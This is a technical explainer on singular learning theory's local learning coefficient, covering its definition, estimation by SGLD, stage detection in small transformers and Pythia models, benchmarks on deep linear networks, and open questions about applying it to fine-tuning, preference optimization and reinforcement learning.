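# The local learning coefficient in fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

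## What the local learning coefficient measures and what changes after pretraining

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students and collaborators developed over roughly two decades. It treats Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where different parameters can give the same function. Its main quantity for a single trained network is the local learning coefficient (LLC, symbol λ), which measures how complex the network's solution is from the shape of the loss around its weights. Researchers estimate the LLC at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and look for marked changes in the curve. A period between two such changes is called a stage. Calling it a stage implies that the changes in the curve accompany changes in what the network computes.

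Most of this work concerns pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers have used LLC estimates to identify stages of pretraining in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. But the models people use have also gone through post-training, which covers all later training on example answers, human preferences and rewards. The mathematics of the LLC fits pretraining fairly well, but whether it fits post-training depends on what the LLC measures.

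### Singular models and volume

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on the distribution (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are generally singular. For example, in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged.

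That symmetry exists everywhere in the space of weights, and on its own it would be a technicality. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the theory becomes interesting because solutions differ in the kind and amount of freedom they have. The LLC quantifies that freedom.

Suppose the weights w∗ are a local minimum of the population loss L, the average loss over the whole data distribution and not over one finite sample. Around w∗ lies a set of weights that do almost as well, with a loss less than ε above L(w∗). Call the volume of that set V(ε). It shrinks as ε goes to zero, and the LLC is the exponent that governs how fast:

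V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is a rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. In most simple cases m equals 1 and the logarithm drops out. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the coefficient by this law. It also interprets λ in terms of bits. Once the error is small, halving it again takes about λ more bits of precision in the weights. A low λ means that many nearby weights perform nearly as well, and in this sense the solution is simple.

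If the loss for a single weight is w², it stays within ε of its minimum while w lies in an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), and the exponent, 1/2, is that weight's contribution to the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the contribution is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the weight must stay within 0.01 of its best value under the w² loss, but only within 0.1 under the w⁴ loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss can take any nearby value, however small ε gets, and contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, the contributions add.

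| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | λ at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 |
| constant (unused weight) | 1 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2 | 3/4 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1/2 |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 |
| u² · v² | 2 | 1/2, with m = 2 |

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss is quadratic in every direction around a minimum, and λ is d/2 at every minimum, so it can't be used to compare them. The row (u + v)² is the simplest exception, and it arises from predicting y from x with the formula y = (u + v)x. The loss depends only on the sum of the two parameters, so it is quadratic in u + v and constant in u − v. λ is therefore 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

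Counting directions is not enough when parameters are multiplied together. For example, the model y = uvx has loss u²v² when the correct output is zero. This loss is minimized on both the u and v axes. At the origin, where they cross, one can move along either axis without raising the loss, but not along both at once. The exponent there is 1/2, the same as elsewhere on the axes, but the multiplicity m = 2 adds a logarithmic factor, so there is a larger volume of low-loss parameters near the origin than near any other point on the axes.

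"Simple" here means simple for this particular network to represent, which is different from simple behaviour. Lau and colleagues build a one-parameter model that blends an identity function with a random lookup table, weighted by w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The identity function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the table is the simpler solution by this measure. They call the example contrived and suspect that the measure is more sensible for real networks. Even so, the example is a reason not to assume that a fine-tuned model behaves more simply because its LLC has fallen.

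### The free energy formula

λ matters for learning because it helps determine the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that gives each setting of the weights a probability in light of n data points. Write L_n for the average negative log-likelihood on those points, that is, minus the log of the probability the model gives them, and φ for the prior. The posterior weight of a region U of parameter space is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL_n(w))φ(w) over U. Minus the logarithm of that integral is the free energy F_n(U), so a region with low free energy holds a large share of the posterior. Watanabe's formula gives its size for large n when w∗ is the best point in the region:

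F_n(U) = nL_n(w∗) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

The λ log n term follows from the volume law. With n data points, weights matter to the integral only if their loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of that set is of order n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

Now compare two regions. Region A holds a simpler solution; region B holds one whose loss is lower by δL and whose LLC is higher by δλ. To leading order the two free energies are equal when nδL = δλ log n, or

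n / log n = δλ / δL

With δλ = 10 and δL = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and the solution is n ≈ 9,100 (logarithms are natural throughout). At 5,000 samples, the loss term favours B by 50 and the complexity term favours A by 85, so A has e^35 times the posterior weight of B. At 20,000 samples, the terms are 200 and 99, so B dominates. In SLT, such a jump of the posterior is called a Bayesian phase transition. Typically, more data moves the posterior from simple, inaccurate solutions towards complex, accurate ones.

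Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked the formula on a tiny network that compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions include regular polygons with one corner for each feature that the network represents well. The pentagon has λ = 7 and loss 0.06874, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and loss 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is higher by 3/2 because it fixes three parameters that are free in the pentagon. The two-term formula predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 samples. Adding an estimate of the bounded term, taken from the prior, raises the prediction by about a third, to 601. This is close to the result of sampling the posterior directly, where the switch came between 600 and 700 samples.

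In that experiment, n is the number of data points, and there is no training by gradient descent. Stage detection in a real network instead plots the LLC against training steps, and the link between the two is a conjecture. Chen and colleagues state that jumps in the posterior and jumps during stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, are not necessarily related. For example, they never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon in their own network. Murfet also told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD lacks a rigorous justification. This weakness is already present in pretraining, before later steps add complications.

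### Estimating the number

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of millions of dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues goes through the posterior instead:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w∗) )

The average E is over weights w drawn from a posterior close to w∗, which perturbs the weights as far as the data allow. The formula multiplies the average rise in loss over these weights by nβ. The average rise is 1/(2nβ) in a quadratic direction and 1/(4nβ) in a quartic one, so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

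The factor β is an inverse temperature. It multiplies the loss in the exponent, so the draws follow exp(−nβL_n(w)) instead of exp(−nL_n(w)), and a smaller β lets them reach points in the basin with higher loss. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because the average loss then matches the free energy in its leading terms. For a million data points, β is about 0.07.

To get the draws they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with noise added on purpose. Each step of size η looks like this:

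w ← w − (η/2) [ nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w∗) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η

Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data, so it takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. The γ term, called the localization, acts like a spring that pulls the draws back towards the checkpoint. Without it, they could drift along unused directions into another solution, and the estimate would describe that solution instead of the checkpoint.

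The quadratic penalty that keeps the sampler near the trained weights also lowers the estimate. For a quadratic direction with curvature h, the estimator returns ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ), so a penalty with γ = nβh halves that direction's contribution. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the localized quantity has the true LLC as its leading coefficient under suitable conditions on γ. Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than single values, provided n, β, γ and η stay the same. For language models, Murfet likewise trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute level. SGLD can also fail as a sampler, and testing it on models with known LLCs can show when this happens.

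### Parts of a network, and small changes in the data

If one part of a network is learning a new skill while the rest goes on memorizing facts, the LLC of the whole network may barely reflect the skill. The refined LLC (rLLC) narrows the measurement in one of two ways. The weight-refined version lets only one component vary, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), and freezes every other weight at its trained value. The data-refined version uses the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the full mixture.

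Refined LLCs need not add up to the full LLC. For the loss (u + v)², the LLC is 1/2 whether u varies alone, v varies alone, or both vary together. When one weight is frozen, it cannot compensate for changes in the other, so only one value of the other weight minimizes the loss. Data refinement has a separate limitation: a checkpoint at a minimum of the full loss need not be at a minimum of the loss on code alone, so the data-refined LLC can be less well justified than the full LLC.

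A related quantity, the susceptibility, measures how some feature of the network would respond to a slight change in the training data. Let φ be the feature, for instance the excess loss that comes from disturbing one attention head, and let ΔL be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) defines the susceptibility as the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes when one mixes in a little of the new data, divided by nβ. The paper shows that this equals −Cov[φ, ΔL], where the covariance is taken across posterior draws. The sign is negative because mixing in the new data takes weight away from draws with high ΔL, so if those draws also have high φ, the average of φ goes down. One can therefore predict the response to a change in the data from samples taken before the change, without retraining.

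### The steps after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and continue training on them. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative log-probability of each next token, but it normally counts only the answer tokens. The dataset is far smaller than the pretraining corpus.

To save memory, developers often train low-rank adapters instead of the full weights. They freeze a weight matrix W and learn a correction BA to it, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared dimension r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product form is singular by construction, because replacing B and A with BM and M⁻¹A gives the same correction for any invertible r-by-r matrix M. If W were a single number, the adapter would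 be a product of two numbers, which is the uv case from the table. An LLC computed by varying only the adapter therefore describes a different model from the full network's LLC, and there is no reason to expect the two to agree.

People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a good one. A reward model is a network, usually a language model that outputs a single number, trained on such comparisons to assign a reward r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. The standard assumption is that a person picks y over y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training minimizes the negative log probability of the choices people made. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences between scores, and this gives the model another unused direction.

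In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers. A reward model scores them, or an automatic check does, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model in this role is the policy, π, and training pushes it to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen reference model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and the KL coefficient κ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, a policy tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Policy-gradient methods follow the gradient of the expected reward, E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]: sample answers, then raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Practical versions subtract a baseline from the reward to cut the noise.

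The optimal policy for this objective has a closed form, π∗(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ). Raising an answer's reward by one unit multiplies its odds by e^(1/κ), which is about 2.7 at κ = 1 and 22,000 at κ = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses that closed form to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for r gives κ log(π∗/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the model under training in the place of π∗ turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the language model itself:

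−log σ( κ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − κ log[π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)] )

with y the answer that people chose. In its basic form DPO trains on a fixed file of comparisons, and the model does not have to write anything during training. Papers on DPO usually call the coefficient β, the same letter as the inverse temperature of the LLC estimator, but the two are unrelated.

### Three conditions

The free energy formula and the estimator rest on conditions that pretraining roughly meets:

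1. The samples come independently from a fixed distribution.
2. The loss is a negative log-likelihood.
3. The checkpoint lies at or near a local minimum of that loss.

The dataset in supervised fine-tuning stays fixed during the run, but it differs from the pretraining corpus, and the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, depends on the data as well as the weights. The same pretrained checkpoint has different LLCs on web text and on the fine-tuning set, so a jump in the LLC curve when fine-tuning begins may come entirely from the change of data. This also applies to reward models and DPO, whose data stays fixed during training unless developers refresh the comparisons with answers from newer versions of the model.

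Reinforcement learning breaks the condition that the data distribution is fixed, because every update to the policy changes the answers it learns from. This also affects the estimator, because SGLD moves to weights w near the checkpoint, and answers sampled from the checkpoint do not directly show how much reward a model with weights w would get. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory by using regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, as the loss. It corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under the weights that produced it. This correction is exact on average but could be very noisy for long texts, because a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000.

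Supervised fine-tuning still meets the likelihood condition, and so do reward models and DPO, whose losses are negative log-likelihoods of human choices. Because the DPO likelihood describes the choice between two answers, the loss stays the same if the model makes both answers less probable by the same factor. An LLC computed from the DPO loss therefore does not reflect that change in behaviour.

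A reward, by contrast, is not the logarithm of a probability. The volume law still holds, since it requires only a well-behaved function with a minimum. One can also replace the ordinary posterior with a Gibbs posterior, proportional to the prior times exp(−nβ × loss), for any loss. But the free energy formula then requires a new proof, because the original relies on the random scatter in loss differences shrinking along with their average near the best weights. This happens automatically if the model can match the true distribution exactly, because all the best weights then give the same distribution. With rewards, the scatter need not vanish, because two policies can earn the same average reward even if one earns it steadily and the other's reward varies widely.

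Rewards also have no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by ten, with β unchanged, lowers the crossing point in the worked example from about 9,100 samples to about 650 but doesn't change either LLC.

Every post-training step makes the requirement of a nearby minimum harder to meet. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge that even in ordinary training the checkpoint is only approximately a minimum. Supervised fine-tuning often makes just a few passes over its data, and it starts from weights near a minimum of a different loss. If the loss is a plain slope g in a single direction, a short calculation shows that the estimator returns −(nβg)²/γ, a meaningless negative number whose size depends on γ, the localization strength the researcher chose.

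In preference optimization, if each comparison appears once and the network can fit them all, the training loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights, because it keeps falling as the margins between chosen and rejected answers grow. Reinforcement learning runs tend to stop when the budget runs out or the test scores level off, and there is little reason to think the policy has reached π∗ by then.

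If a condition fails, the estimate may stop measuring local volume, in which case its curve means little. The estimate may also remain sound but jump because the data or the reward changed, even though what the network computes did not. For each kind of post-training, the questions are therefore whether the estimate is still valid when a given condition fails, and whether researchers can still infer stages from it.

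## What stage detection has shown in pretraining

In 2023, the evidence that LLC estimates track learning came from toy networks such as the polygon model of Chen and colleagues. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) then tried the method on two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and later pretraining studies built on their results.

### Stages in two small transformers

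One of the two is a language model with about 3 million parameters. It has two layers of attention heads but none of the MLP layers of a full transformer. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps to predict the next token in part of the Pile, a public collection of text.

The other model has about 50,000 parameters and learned a synthetic regression task. Each input is a series of pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus noise. Each series has its own vector t, so the model must estimate t from the earlier pairs to predict the next y well. This is a simple case of in-context learning, where a model uses examples in its input to improve at a task while its weights stay fixed.

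Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time came close to zero. A stage is then a stretch of rise or fall between two plateaus. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time scale and the threshold for "close to zero". Once those choices are made, the procedure needs no further human judgment. It found five stages in the language model (LM) and five in the regression model (LR):

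| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions; predicts common short sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning appears |
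| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero whatever the context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning appears |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still on large inputs |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The last column comes from measurements that do not use the LLC. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The mismatch was smallest around the end of the stage, at only 0.3 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) above the lowest possible value. For LM2, they zeroed the model's positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text. This barely changed the loss before the LM1–LM2 boundary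 but raised it afterwards.

The induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022, formed during LM3 and LM4. The circuit completes repeated patterns. If the name "Dursley" has already appeared in a text and a new word starts with "D", the circuit raises the probability of "urs". A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, and an induction head in the second layer uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. The attention pattern of previous-token heads strengthened over LM3 and LM4, while the pattern of induction heads strengthened during LM4. Over the same period, the loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss on the 50th, which is a standard sign of in-context learning.

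However, these changes began before the boundaries. The heads that later formed the circuit began to read from and write to shared parts of the network's internal state during LM2, before attention patterns or outputs changed measurably.

In the regression model, the LLC fell by 56 over LR3 and LR4 while the loss on typical inputs kept improving. Over the same period, many weights in the final normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal values, went to zero. The output then no longer depended on many of the other parameters, which would lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They have no similar explanation for the small dip in LM3.

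These later stages also give the strongest reason to track something other than the loss. In the regression model, the loss curve clearly shows the boundaries on either side of LR2, but not the two later ones. The loss fell by only 0.12 over the 280,000 steps of LR3 and LR4, and it showed no sign that the model was getting worse on large inputs. In the language model, none of the boundaries is clearly visible in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues also tried the usual curvature measures, which are based on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). In the regression model, these detected only one of the four boundaries.

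The stages were fairly stable across training runs. In five runs with different initial weights and data orderings, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, although LM5 split into two stages in three of them. All five regression runs had the same five stages.

Even in pretraining, the estimator's theory did not cover most of the checkpoints it was used on, because checkpoints in the middle of training are typically not local minima. The estimates were still stable as long as the localization was strong enough. Why this happens is an open problem, according to Hoogland and colleagues, who suggest that the estimator may return the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights.

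### Attention heads and the multigram circuit

An LLC curve for the whole network shows when something changed but not which part of the network changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated a weight-refined LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in the same two-layer language model (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2025). The 16 curves looked similar early in training and then diverged.

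Wang and colleagues clustered the heads by their LLC curves and separately classified them by behaviour. Some heads attend mostly to the previous token, some to the current token, and two are induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because disabling one tends to harm the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of typically three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. The clusters matched the behavioural types. In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs also tended to have memorized more multigrams, while those with lower LLCs tended to follow simple rules such as induction or closing a bracket, as expected if the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a head. But 16 heads are a small sample, and the multigram type is partly defined by not fitting the other types.

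Wang and colleagues used data refinement to make testable predictions. They expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on the full training data, because code is full of repeated names and syntax. They expected multigram heads that specialize in sequences rare in code to have lower LLCs on code. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on the full data but different LLCs on code, which suggested that one of them specialized in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn and looked at the tokens where the loss rose most, the head with the higher LLC on code did matter more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

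Wang and colleagues found the multigram circuit in a similar way. A one-layer transformer can predict only fairly simple multigrams, and the two-layer model starts to behave differently from it around LM3. They suspected that heads in the two layers then began to cooperate on harder multigrams, which made them worse at some simple ones. To check, they measured each head's LLC on data generated by a one-layer transformer. These LLCs were close to those on ordinary text early in training but became lower around LM3.

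Most of the heads with the largest relative drop had turned into induction heads or taken on other roles, which readily explained the drop. Surprisingly, the first-layer multigram heads were also among those with the largest drop, even though disabling them harmed mainly multigram prediction throughout training. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that these heads had switched from predicting multigrams themselves to passing information to multigram heads in the second layer.

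They tested this on a second-layer head that helps to close brackets. They used path patching, replacing the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with average values only in the input to the bracket head. This raised the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the stage of training when, under their hypothesis, the switch happens. With unnested parentheses, the same change harmed performance during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly one head uses another's output also rose during LM4 between the multigram heads of the two layers.

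This is better evidence than a match between a boundary and a known event, because the LLC estimates pointed to a structure that nobody had described. Path patching and the other tools then provided the evidence that the structure exists. The LLC curves alone would also have fit other explanations, such as the first-layer heads simply forgetting.

### Compressibility in models up to 6.9B parameters

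Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so researchers need another quantity to compare the estimates with. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same data in the same order. The models they used ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000.

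The link between the LLC and compression comes from the volume law. Suppose one rounds each of d weights to a grid with spacing h. The rounding can move the weights anywhere within a cell of volume about h^d. For the loss to rise by no more than ε, that cell should fit inside the set of weights with loss within ε of the minimum, whose volume is about ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives the precision each weight needs:

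bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

At a fixed tolerance, a model with a higher LLC should therefore need a finer grid. The argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the low-loss region.

Urdshals and colleagues rounded all of a model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values (quantization), choosing the range of values that did the least damage. They looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. For each model, compressibility and the estimated LLC had a nearly linear relationship over a range of checkpoints. The straight-line fits, which excluded some checkpoints, had R² of at least 0.98, including at 6.9B parameters.

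Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller matrices, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but in the 6.9B model the relationship flattened late in training. Adding random noise proportional to each weight had roughly the expected effect, but the results for noise of a fixed size were more complicated. When they removed attention heads at random and retrained the models, the results were so irregular that they did not compare them with the LLC.

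The LLC and the number of values required for quantization fit closely, but both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the required number of values against the training step, and the curves looked similar. The fit therefore cannot show that the LLC is more informative about compressibility than the step count is. A stronger test would compare models with different LLCs at the same training step.

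The absolute values do not match either. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list their estimates, which were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, as unrealistic. Under the formula, a model with an LLC of 500 and 6.9 billion weights would need less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but even a grid with three values takes about 1.6 bits per weight.

The study also did not test stage detection. In the models above 70 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly during training, so a method based on plateaus would detect little. Stages may still exist in these models, but finding them may require refined LLCs or more closely spaced checkpoints.

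### The gradient-descent objection

The main theoretical objection to all of these studies is that Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian posteriors, not gradient descent. A posterior can jump from one solution to a distant one as soon as their free energies cross, but gradient descent has to pass through the weights in between and may never reach the second one. No theorem guarantees that it visits solutions in the order in which the posterior concentrates on them.

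Chen and colleagues replied with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever gradient descent moves a network from one solution to another, a Bayesian phase transition occurs between the same two solutions at some sample size. The converse need not hold, so the hypothesis is consistent with the jump from pentagon to hexagon that they saw in the posterior but never in training.

Chen and colleagues argue that the posterior concentrates around the same points in weight space where gradient descent slows down. These are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In the polygon model, they could derive many of these points mathematically. They then ran gradient descent from 400 starting points drawn from the posterior at n = 100, and from other points near a square. The loss curves plateaued at the values expected from the known critical points.

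They listed eight transitions between critical points in these runs, and the estimated LLC rose in every one. This matters because the crossing condition, n / log n = δλ / δL, can be met only if the critical point with lower loss also has the higher LLC. Their analysis suggests that six of the eight transitions have Bayesian antecedents, but it is inconclusive for the other two. At small n, the constant terms the condition omits can affect the result.

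The transformer experiments pose a problem for the hypothesis. In stages LM3, LR3 and LR4, the loss and the LLC both fell. If these stages are moves from one solution to another, the later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so to leading order the posterior gives it more weight at every sample size. There is then no sample size at which the posterior switches from one solution to the other, and the delay of 40,000 steps before LR3 began must have some other cause. Chen and colleagues had already identified a falling LLC as the main obstacle to a transition having a Bayesian antecedent. Hoogland and colleagues note that a fall in the LLC lowers the free energy, but they concede that current theories of neural network development do not account for these stages.

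Stage detection can also be defended without relying on Bayesian learning. Hoogland and colleagues point to the mathematics of dynamical systems, where the shape of a potential near its degenerate points can govern how a system develops in stages. This makes a link between the LLC and training plausible, but it does not predict when a transition will happen or guarantee that the LLC will show it.

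Even if the antecedent hypothesis is true, it does not give a way to convert a sample size into a number of training steps or explain why gradient descent makes one move rather than another. The evidence for it comes from a network whose critical points are largely known. Nobody has a list of critical points for a transformer, so nobody can check whether a stage in its training has an antecedent. In late 2025, Urdshals and colleagues still described the theory for Bayesian learning as mature and the findings for gradient descent as empirical.

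### What "validated" meant

In the transformer study, the researchers counted a stage as validated if they found a change in behaviour or structure at roughly the same time. They looked for these changes after drawing the boundaries and had a range of measurements to choose from, some of which may well change near any given boundary. They reported the stages where they found no change, but they did not fix a list of measurements in advance and count how often a change occurred without a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus, so the absence of a boundary is weak evidence that nothing changed.

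The checks also relied on earlier work. The induction circuit was well known by 2024, with established ways to measure it. The multigram circuit was new, but its test used bracket matching, where the right answer is easy to specify. Researchers have since applied LLC methods to a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. A typical post-training run has no comparable list of mechanisms to look for.

Each training run kept the same objective and data distribution throughout, so a change of data or reward could not have caused a bend in the LLC curve, as it can in post-training. Urdshals and colleagues state that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They think the loss and the LLC may still be useful indicators there, but regard this as an open question for theory and experiment.

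## Tests of the estimator against known answers

The LLC depends only on the loss function and the weights, and it is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero. A sampler never reaches that limit, and its estimate also depends on the inverse temperature, localization, step size, run length and batch noise. A difference in estimates between two checkpoints can therefore come from the network or from the sampler. To tell which, researchers need cases where they know the LLC independently of the sampler.

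### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's loss is highly degenerate because neighbouring layers have the same symmetry as the two factors of a low-rank adapter. The exact LLC can also be derived mathematically. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among a network's optimal weights.

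Lau and colleagues tested SGLD on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They generated the weights at random and compared each estimate with the lowest LLC the network could have. An estimate above this lower bound might have been right or too high.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) replaced the bound with exact values, using a result of Lehalleur and Rimányi that gives the LLC of any optimal point from the ranks of products of its consecutive matrices. The benchmark includes "special" points, which are the most degenerate, in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. It also includes "generic" points, which are typically less degenerate, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating their exact LLC quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow.

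One test compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two adaptive versions that rescale each weight's step using recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two methods with momentum. All five had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive samplers worked over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, which matters more for stage detection than getting the absolute values right.

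SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at generic points. If a network moves into a more degenerate solution during training, its true LLC falls, and SGLD would tend to exaggerate the fall.

Samplers also differ in how visibly they fail. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD returns values far above d/2, the theoretical maximum, or no number at all. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces don't clearly show it. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried RMSPropSGLD and SGLD on the attention heads of a four-layer transformer, where the true LLC is unknown. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not.

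There is no proof that local sampling with SGLD should work, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call its success an open theoretical problem. The usual convergence guarantees for SGLD require that the gradient grow no faster than linearly in the weights. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even with two layers the gradient grows cubically and the guarantees do not apply.

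The benchmark also omits some important cases. In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal weights. The benchmark therefore contains no minimum like that of the loss w⁴, which has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4. Every test point is an exact minimum, unlike most checkpoints from the middle of training.

### Batch noise and finite temperature

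The standard estimator needs the loss at the checkpoint as a baseline. In 2019 Toru Imai proposed an alternative that does not:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · Var[L_n(w)]

In a quadratic direction, the variance of the loss is 1/(2(nβ)²), so the variance formula also gives a learning coefficient of 1/2. But large models are evaluated on small batches, and the measured loss varies from batch to batch even when the weights don't change. The formula includes this variation in its estimate, although it doesn't come from the geometry of the loss.

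Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, evaluates each draw on several batches, estimates the noise from the spread within each draw, and subtracts it. Cai tested this on the losses u² and u²v², both with an LLC of 1/2, after adding an unknown constant and random noise. The inverse temperature was 10,000, and the averages over five trials were:

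| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rise above the true minimum | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean rise above the lowest loss observed | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, noise subtracted | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The second estimator failed because noise made the lowest observed loss about 0.001 too low, and multiplying by 10,000 turned this into an error of 10. The third failed because noise added 6.25 to the variance term.

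Even the better estimates differ from 1/2, only partly because of sampling error. For u², the step size alone raises the variance-based estimate from 0.50 to 0.554. For u²v², an ideal sampler with infinitely small steps would return 0.425 at this temperature and localization. As the inverse temperature rises, the gap shrinks in proportion to one over a logarithm. By Cai's formula, with the same localization, the estimate would come within 0.01 of the LLC only at an inverse temperature above 10^41, which is too high to use in practice.

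Cai then trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance estimate fell by 242 on average, while the estimate corrected for noise rose by 48. The two moved in opposite directions in all five networks. Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value at epoch 40.

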